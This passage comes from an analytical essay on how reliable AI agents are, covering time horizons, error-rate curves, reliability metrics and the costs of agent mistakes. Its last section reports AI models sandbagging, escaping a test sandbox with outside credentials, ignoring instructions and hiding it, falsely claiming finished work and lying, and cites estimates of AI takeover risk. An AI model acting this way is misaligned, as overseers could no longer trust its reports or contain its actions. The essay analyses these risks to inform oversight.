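| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

These differences make the trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose half of the tasks a team delegates are monitoring and half are writing code to run models. At the rates in the table, its agents succeed 52% of the time. If the team learns to delegate 80% monitoring tasks instead, the rate rises to 68% with no change in the model. But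 OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time, which could hide some of the models' improvement.

Researchers value the agents highly despite these failure rates. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work, because a researcher can discard a bad result and try again. But someone has to recognise the bad results, and according to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

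### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

Google DeepMind published a similar chart in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of it. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

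In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used both companies' data to estimate their agents' 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes for Google. To estimate what benchmarks would predict, he converted newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. He based the conversion on models that METR had tested, among which the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. The results were roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's.

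Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failures that occur when researchers give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, or when the agents' tools break. This favours the AI, but it is fair in a comparison with benchmarks, whose designers try to remove such problems. The unadjusted figure is more useful to a manager, because unclear requests and broken tools are part of the job.

The gap could also look too large for several other reasons. METR measures how long tasks take capable newcomers, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well. Naam acknowledges estimates that experts may be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold. The benchmark figure is also extrapolated, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. An error of five index points would double or halve the ratio, and OpenAI says its models score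 higher on its own version of the index than on the original.

Mistakes by the AI classifier matter more at 80% than at 50%. If it wrongly marks one success in ten as a failure, agents have to succeed 89% of the time for the measured rate to reach 80%. Other errors would make the gap look too small, since researchers probably avoid giving agents jobs they expect to go badly, and the classifier may accept work that only looks finished.

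The choice of 80% has a large effect of its own. A rough calculation shows this by fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two published rates for each month, treating the two ranges as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, between METR's long-run and recent doubling times. The 80% horizon hardly grew. People who expect rapid gains and people who expect persistent problems could therefore both cite OpenAI's data correctly.

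The 80% values are sensitive to small changes in OpenAI's two rates because they extend the curve to much shorter tasks than those rates describe. If October's rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be about 10 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and the one here doesn't. But a plausible explanation for the pattern is that agents are getting better at long tasks, while short tasks still fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request or missing context.

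The usual objection to Naam's conclusion is based on the rate of growth. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania takes Naam's chart as a sign that benchmark graphs can mislead, but he also quotes a critic of his scepticism. The critic points to exponential growth on METR's measure, Epoch's index and the research benchmark RE-Bench, and argues that these trends suggest very short timelines. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a large gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 22 months at METR's recent pace and 35 months at its long-run pace. But the objection holds only if reliable performance on real tasks improves as fast as benchmark scores, and Naam's four months of OpenAI data suggest that it has improved more slowly.

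A second objection is that METR found progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, probably with AI's help. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures, so his comparison may miss agents that are doing better. Still, METR's finding doesn't contradict his, because agents that need frequent correction can greatly speed up research if skilled people are there to correct them.

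### AI as a normal technology

Even if agents come to handle real tasks as well as benchmark tasks, Narayanan's argument that organisations need decades to rearrange work would still apply. He and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor set it out in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through the economy as earlier general-purpose technologies did, though they expect it to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution.

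Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, published in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor. He describes four stages, using software as the example:

1. Models gain new abilities.
2. Developers build products that make those abilities useful, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn how to work with the products. Programmers first tried "vibe coding", in which they describe what they want and leave the code to the AI, and then developed more careful methods for serious software.
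4. Organisations and industries rearrange themselves around the technology.

The fourth stage is the slowest, and Narayanan says it has not really begun, even in software. He speculates that it might end with each team having its own custom programs, and perhaps no need for separate software companies. That would require changes in training, hiring and management that a better model doesn't bring about by itself. On this view, an employer may keep human reviewers long after they stop being necessary, because its contracts, job descriptions and lines of responsibility are built around a person checking the model's work.

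He makes one explicit exception, saying the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself recursively. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also tested how close agents are to doing research alone. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two "shadow evaluations", in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts outright.

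The agents' behaviour, as recorded in their logs, may explain this. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of trying something new. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A benchmark with a clear score would reveal few of these weaknesses, because the agent can use the score to check whether an idea is working.

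Two cases are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The logs are better evidence than the reviewers' verdicts, because abandoning a promising idea on bad data is a mistake no matter who reviews it.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will change work. Factory owners had to build new factories, but companies can run AI agents on computers they already have. Customers are also paying for AI much sooner than forecasters expected. OpenAI's data show some reorganisation within months. In May, agents did the equivalent of half an eight-hour workday per researcher each day, and by October they did 5.7 workdays. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments saw attendance fall, and one team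 stopped holding them.

This is evidence against the claim that adaptation has not begun, but OpenAI is far from a typical employer. Its staff build the agents they use, and the median researcher's usage in October would have cost about $2,400 a day at customer prices, which is more than a shop could spend to replace a refund clerk.

Another reply is that if AI is already speeding up AI research, the discontinuity may be close, and a framework that applies only until then offers little help with planning. thezvi sees no clear bottleneck between METR's finding and full self-improvement. This is a serious objection to using the framework to forecast what AI laboratories will achieve. It is weaker for ordinary businesses, because METR studied one laboratory and did not measure how quickly anyone else changes the way they work.

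### Evidence that would change each side's mind

OpenAI's next reports could settle part of the dispute if the company's scoring stays the same. Starting from Naam's figure of 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach about 52 minutes a year later if it doubled every seven months, or about 110 minutes if it doubled every 131 days. A result in that range would show that reliable performance on real work can improve as fast as benchmark performance, and Naam's supporters should then expect the gap to close. If the horizon is still below 25 minutes while benchmark horizons keep doubling, people who expect rapid gains should stop applying benchmark doubling times to unsupervised work.

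Results on each kind of work matter as much as the average. People who expect persistent problems should change their minds if the lowest rates in OpenAI's table catch up with the highest, if agents pass 90% on the Remote Labor Index and on projects that involve talking to the client, or if expert reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper start accepting agents' open-ended research. If scores rise only on work that a computer can check, that strengthens their explanation of the gap.

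Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about adaptation requires evidence from ordinary employers. The claim would be wrong if many hospitals, insurers and shops rebuilt their operations around agents within a few years and got much more done as a result. If agents passed every test above and most companies still worked in much the same way ten years later, the claim would be right and many forecasts of economic upheaval would be wrong.

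An employer can run a smaller version of this test without waiting for the AI companies. The shop could set aside 300 past refund cases, including the messy ones, and have each new model handle all of them. Experienced clerks would judge the complete result, including the payment, the reply to the customer and the note in the file, without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. The cases stay the same, so changes in what staff delegate can't affect the trend.

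## Turning a capability forecast into an error rate

A manager who wants to stop checking an agent's work needs to know how often the agent will be wrong on the tasks it does. A 50% time horizon gives only the task length at which the agent fails half the time, and hardly anyone would leave an agent unchecked at that failure rate. To estimate the failure rate on shorter tasks, a forecaster has to assume how quickly it falls as tasks get shorter. Two reasonable assumptions can give rates that differ by a factor of 15.

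### A constant chance of failure

The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

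S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a T50 of 12 hours completes half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks.

The horizon for any success rate p is the task length t at which S(t) = p, which is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 of T50, the 90% horizon is 0.15, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69. From 90% upward, each tenfold cut in the failure rate divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

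A constant hazard makes sense if a task is a chain of steps and one wrong step ruins the result. It fits badly where success depends on a single idea. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same formula as a starting assumption for Project Euler's mathematical puzzles, but notes that many of them depend more on one correct insight than on a long derivation without errors.

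### The logistic curve

METR's logistic curve assumes instead that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time task length doubles. Two known horizons are enough to determine the whole curve. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80% success and 99 to 1 at 99%, so

T99 = T50 × (T80/T50)^(ln 99/ln 4)

and the exponent is about 3.31. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. A constant hazard with the same 50% horizon gives about 10 minutes.

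The error rates for this agent differ most on short tasks:

| Task length | Error rate, constant hazard | Error rate, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 19% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 94% | 70% |

A shop's refund agent might handle 200 refunds a day, each of which would take a clerk two minutes. If the agent followed the same curves, it would make one error every two or three days under a constant hazard and about six errors a day under the logistic curve. Its horizon may be different, but the same problem would arise with any horizon.

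The constant-hazard figures are too optimistic for this agent. They imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the agent's actual 80% horizon is 70 minutes. The agent isn't unusual in this respect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts they would be about three times shorter.

### When agents might reach 99% on one-hour tasks

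If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, every horizon doubles at the same pace. Under a constant hazard, the agent's 99% horizon has to grow from 10 minutes to 60, which takes 2.5 doublings. Under the logistic curve, it has to grow from 19 seconds to 60 minutes, which takes 7.6 doublings. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, the growth would take about 11 months under a constant hazard and about 32 months under the logistic curve.

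The table adds the slower seven-month doubling time, and a second starting point based on METR's May 2026 estimates for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Starting horizons (50% and 80%) | Curve | 99% horizon at the start | Months to reach one hour, fast pace | Months to reach one hour, slow pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours and 70 minutes | Constant hazard | 10 minutes | 11 | 18 |
| 12 hours and 70 minutes | Logistic | 19 seconds | 32 | 53 |
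| 16 hours and 3.1 hours | Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 9 | 15 |
| 16 hours and 3.1 hours | Logistic | 4 minutes | 17 | 27 |

On the logistic curve, Mythos Preview's 99% horizon is 13 times as long as the earlier agent's, although its 50% horizon is only a third longer. Most of that gain comes from its longer 80% horizon. The result is fragile because METR could not measure the 50% horizon well. If that horizon were 30 hours, which is within METR's interval, the same formula would give a 99% horizon of about one minute. An agent that did better on long tasks would then appear to do worse on very short ones, only because a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons produces a flatter curve in the formula.

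All these dates are for METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks, and they depend on the curve keeping its shape. OpenAI's records of its own agents suggest that the shape may change in real work, since the 50% horizon there more than doubled between March and October while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

A few faulty tasks are enough to make a 99% horizon unreliable, which is partly why METR doesn't publish one. If two short tasks in a hundred have a broken scoring program, a perfect agent scores 98% and can never reach 99%. Wrong task lengths also distort the horizon. If METR lists an hour-long task as taking five minutes, an agent that fails it seems to have failed at something easy. METR expects such errors to make 80% horizons look too short (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026), so the 19 seconds above may be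 too short as well.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall with task length. A shape parameter of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve fitted better than the logistic for seven models and worse for seven others. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR's suite has 228, so collecting more data of the same kind would not soon settle which curve is right.

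In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes from these results that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong. He adds that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The hazard may only appear to fall. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. At a length of 30 minutes, the agent completes 74% of the safer tasks and 4% of the riskier ones. Almost all its successes on longer tasks are on the safer ones, so the overall hazard falls toward 1% per minute even though each task's hazard stays constant.

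Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For five leading models in the older version of the suite, there was evidence of a rising hazard, but in the newer version the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the lengths. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued, which METR's data can't confirm. A supervisor who can check a long job only once would do best to check early if the hazard falls and late if it rises, but current data don't justify either rule.

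### Failures that belong to the task

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest. The second pattern is much more useful to supervisors, because they can learn which tasks to check. GPT-5 fell between the two in METR's tests, where its results varied from run to run on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it succeeds half the time on that third, seeing it succeed once at a task raises the chance that it will succeed at the same task again from 50% to 83%.

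Zhao cites two further results that support this. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. The 50% horizon for succeeding in four out of four runs was also only about 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding in a single run, whereas it would have been four times shorter if every task had the same constant hazard.

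Failure therefore depends partly on the task, which is a reason to review by type of task. Suppose the shop's agent gets 50 refunds wrong out of 1,000. Two of the errors are among 900 refunds for lost parcels, and the other 48 are among 100 disputes about damage. A clerk who reviews only the disputes sees 96% of the errors while checking a tenth of the refunds.

The shop can't find these types just by running the agent twice and comparing the answers. That reveals the cases where its answers differ, but an agent that misreads a clause in the returns policy will probably misread it the same way each time.

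Failures also cluster more in some kinds of work than in others. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a sceptical essay from June 2026, lists benchmark scores for single attempts and for several successes in a row. On a banking support test, GPT-5.5 succeeded at about 37% of single attempts and four times out of four on about 21% of tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. On a tax test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 78% on single attempts and 29% for five out of five, which is exactly what equally hard tasks would give. Real tax questions are unlikely to be so uniform, and someone may have calculated the 29% from the 78% instead of measuring it. If the 29% is accurate, sorting tax questions by type would not help a reviewer.

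### The Princeton reliability study

The most detailed attempt to measure reliability separately from average success is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The team at Princeton University borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
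| Robustness | Accuracy retained when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the violations that do occur |

Outcome consistency uses the agent's success rate p on each task over several runs. Its formula is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

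A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. With five runs, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent. The team intended this because they wanted a measure that didn't just repeat accuracy.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. The team sorted an agent's answers into groups by confidence, and calculated

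1 − Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. For example, suppose an agent is 90% confident about 100 refunds and gets 80 right, and is 60% confident about another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so it scores 0.95.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing. An AI judge checked whether the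 agents had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had already solved. They usually chose similar actions on each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did worse when someone reworded a request.

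Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. But wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench, which is a bad sign for the shop.

Agents may make far fewer mistakes than they did two years ago, even though the overall score has risen only slightly. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcome consistency accounts for only a ninth of it. Variation in the agent's actions and costs accounts for two ninths, though a customer who gets the right refund won't care about either. Another two ninths come from coping with failed tools and changed formats, where most models were already close to the maximum. Someone deciding how much to supervise an agent should use the separate metrics, along with the agent's accuracy.

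The team acknowledges that two benchmarks, each run with one set of surrounding software, cover a narrow slice of real work. The results also don't cover the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Twenty-six tasks with five attempts each are too few to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one, so even perfect scores on τ-bench would not show that an agent could issue refunds unsupervised.

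### Fabricated answers and confidence

Some errors are harder to catch because the agent states something it made up as fact. Rabanser and colleagues describe a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot told him he could claim one after his trip, without warning him that it might be wrong. He bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

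Training can encourage this kind of guessing. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours guessing. Benchmarks with the same scoring rule add to the pressure. On a 100-question test, a model that can reliably answer 70 questions and guesses the rest with a 20% success rate scores 76 and gives 24 false answers. If it answered "I don't know" to the other 30 instead, it would give no false answers but would score 70 and rank lower.

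If a test deducts c points for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). A penalty of one point makes the threshold 50%, and a penalty of nine points makes it 90%. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models for better calibration, but the developers keep their methods secret.

There is no single current rate of fabrication, because it depends on the questions and on what counts as an invention. Arachne's figures show how widely measures of factual error vary:

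- On FACTS, a set of four tests of factual accuracy, the leading model in June 2026 was GPT-5.5 with about 71%. The remaining 29% can include misread images and other ordinary mistakes as well as inventions.
- On SciConBench, which asks for conclusions from medical research, between 44% and 84% of answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the expert review. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now old.
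- On a test that removes information an agent needs, models initially solved 4% to 24% of tasks within three attempts, compared with about 75% to 89% when they had all the information. To succeed, they had to notice the gap and ask about it.

The last result matters most to the shop, whose customers often leave out the order number or delivery date. An agent that assumes these details may refund the wrong order, when asking for them would take the customer a minute.

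A supervisor can use an agent's confidence to choose which cases to send to a clerk only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An agent that is 95% confident about every refund and gets 95% right is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't use its confidence to find the other 5%. The agent also needs discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measure as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. A shop should therefore check its own agent's discrimination before using the agent's confidence to decide which cases a person sees.

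### Whether reliability follows capability

Those who expect reliability to follow capability after a delay can cite METR's data. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. On this view, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks today will complete nearly all of them in a few years. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are.

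METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 support Gary Marcus's objection that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as those of older models, so it was almost no improvement for anyone who needed 80% success.

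By May 2026, however, METR's estimate of the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about seven times as long as the one for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the gain is too large to dismiss. The 80% horizon seems to have stalled and then caught up, as people who expect a delay would predict. One such episode is weak evidence about the 99% horizon, for which nobody has a trend to extend.

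Arachne goes further than Marcus, claiming that AI will probably remain unreliable well into the future. The essay argues that the effective computing power behind AI has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022, yet no model reaches 90% on any of ten realistic benchmarks. It also predicts that extra training will help less where a computer can't check the answers. The second argument is plausible and fits OpenAI's uneven results across kinds of work. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence because they mix unreliability with inability. Claude Fable 5 scored 3% on one test of long office projects, which shows that it couldn't do the projects rather than that it did them inconsistently. Researchers also design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so low scores on them are weak evidence about easier work that agents already do well.

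The evidence suggests that 80% reliability follows capability on tidy tasks, though not smoothly, but the evidence for real work is thinner and less encouraging. A planner can reasonably forecast the 80% horizon from its own trend, but shouldn't use a 50% horizon to predict when AI will reach 99% reliability and then schedule staff cuts around that date.

### Measuring the error rate directly

The shop can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the agent on its set of 300 past refunds. If the agent makes no errors on them, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar cases is below about 1%. In general, n cases without an error put the upper limit at about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 error-free cases. If the agent makes three errors in 300, the best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

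Because failures cluster, the shop needs to test enough cases of each type. An agent that gets a quarter of damage disputes wrong would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time, so a test with 290 lost parcels and 10 damage disputes could show no errors. If the shop has adjusted the agent's instructions to fix errors in the old cases, it also has to test the agent on new ones.

The shop can then base its forecast on these results. If successive models get 8%, 4% and 2% of disputes wrong, the shop has a trend in the error rate it cares about, and the next model might get 1% wrong. The shop can check this with a fresh test before moving any clerk to other work.

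## Allowing for larger failures and for misaligned behaviour

The harm an agent does depends on its error rate, the number of tasks it handles and the severity of each mistake. The last two tend to grow when a better model arrives, because people give more capable agents larger jobs and wider permissions, and the remaining mistakes are often harder to notice. Some failures are misaligned behaviour, which comes from what the agent is trying to do rather than from mistakes, so greater skill doesn't remove it.

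### More tasks and costlier mistakes

The expected harm per day is

N × p × s

where N is the number of tasks, p is the error rate and s is the average cost of an error. Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 200 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong, at a cost of $40 each. The shop loses $80 a day from two errors. Then a better model gets only 0.1% wrong, so the shop lets it handle refunds for hundreds of other sellers on its website, 9,000 a day in all. Errors per task have fallen tenfold and tasks have risen 45-fold, so total errors rise 4.5-fold, to nine a day. If the shop also trusts the agent with larger disputes and the average error now costs $200, the daily loss is $1,800, or 22.5 times what it was.

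This may still be worthwhile, because the loss per refund has halved, from 40 cents to 20, and the extra work may earn far more than it costs. But a shop that had budgeted for a tenth of its old losses would have set aside far too little. To keep total losses at $80, the error rate would have to fall 225-fold, to about one in 22,500.

Rare disasters can cost more than all the ordinary errors combined. Suppose one task in a million leads the agent to refund every order in the database, at a cost of $500,000. The shop can expect this about once in 14 years at 200 tasks a day, or about every four months at 9,000. This adds an average of 50 cents to the cost of each task, more than twice as much as the ordinary errors do, yet a test on 3,000 past cases would have a 99.7% chance of missing it. The shop therefore needs to limit how much the agent can pay out in a day, whatever the agent's measured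 error rate.

Many errors can also happen at once, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. An average of nine errors a day could mean nine unrelated errors every day, or it could mean that on one day in a thousand a badly worded policy update makes all 9,000 refunds wrong. At $200 each, those refunds would cost $1.8 million.

### Mistakes that are harder to notice

A weak agent might refund $3,000 for a $30 kettle, which any clerk would spot. A better agent rarely does that. Most of its errors are in cases the clerk would also find difficult, and it explains its decisions well. It might wrongly apply last month's returns policy to a complicated exchange, then justify the decision clearly and politely.

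Anthropic's staff saw something similar when they worked with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. These weaknesses were milder than in some earlier models, but they can make unfinished work look finished.

If people check a model's work less because its mistakes have become rare, they can also lose protection against deliberate misbehaviour. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists sandbagging, which means deliberately doing poor work, as one concern. A model that sandbagged on safety research could write buggy code or pursue unpromising ideas, and each instance would look like an innocent error. Part of Anthropic's protection is that its staff don't trust the model to be reliable, so they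 review its code and validate important results. These checks are meant to catch honest mistakes, but they also limit the damage from sandbagging. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable.

### Misbehaviour that skill does not remove

Suppose a developer trains the refund agent to close as many complaints as possible. A weak agent closes them by solving the customer's problem, because it can't find another way. A more capable one might learn to promise refunds it never sends, because customers then stop writing for a while. More skill gives this agent more ways to raise its count, so the developer has to change what the training rewards to fix the problem.

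Anthropic found a milder pattern in Mythos Preview. The model occasionally ignored instructions in order to get past a technical obstacle, even when this could cause damage. It was usually open about what it was doing and seemed to be trying to finish the assigned job. Anthropic's automated monitoring found it being dishonest about such actions, or making them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses. At that rate, a company generating 100 million responses a day could still have up to 200 such cases daily, plus any that the monitoring missed.

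### How a better-behaved model can carry more risk

The system card for Mythos Preview called the model Anthropic's best-aligned by a significant margin, but also said it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released" (quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*).

Anthropic's risk report explains how a model can behave better and still pose more risk. A model causes harm through misbehaviour only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Suppose an old agent tries to get around a restriction in one job in 1,000 and succeeds 10% of the time, so it gets through once in 10,000 jobs. A new agent tries half as often but succeeds 60% of the time, so it gets through three times in 10,000 jobs. If the new agent also has access to more sensitive systems, each success does more damage. Anthropic concluded that safeguards have to improve faster as models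 become more capable, because keeping the old ones would let the risk grow.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why the risk rises. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down is more likely to become seriously misaligned without its developer noticing. Companies also use a more capable model more widely and give it more freedom. And a more capable model has a better chance of succeeding if it acts against its developer. The last two reasons would raise the risk even if alignment stayed the same.

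The essay also gives rough numbers for models whose developers make no special effort against hidden misalignment. It estimates that AI that triples the speed of AI research poses a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking control of the world. The figure rises to about 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold, and to 25% for AI that can fully automate it. These are one author's guesses, and they would be lower for models that still write out their reasoning legibly. They matter mainly for their pattern, in which risk rises steeply and most of it comes late. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled would put current models below the first level, though METR measured from a different baseline.

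Anthropic's ratings of the risk of serious harm from misaligned models rose during 2026. The early ratings below come from its *Sabotage Risk Report*, the April report and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
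| June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The change in August mostly reflected lower confidence. Anthropic explained in the September system card that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which made the change, lists among its limitations that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be stronger than the Mythos models on sale and that Anthropic had no plans to release it.

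Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling its models safe, so its admissions of higher risk are more persuasive than its reassurances. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside blogger known as thezvi who expects full self-improvement soon, tentatively agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from the latest model remained low.

### Whether training and monitoring can keep up

The usual reply is that developers can train newer models to follow instructions better and watch them with better tools. There is good evidence that the training can work. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials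 from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 came out only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1 and was more capable, so capability and bad behaviour don't have to rise together.

Progress has been less steady on broader measures. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than its predecessor and was more likely to report flawed code, but that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse overall than the older Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished, but more likely than other recent Claude models to lie when instructed to.

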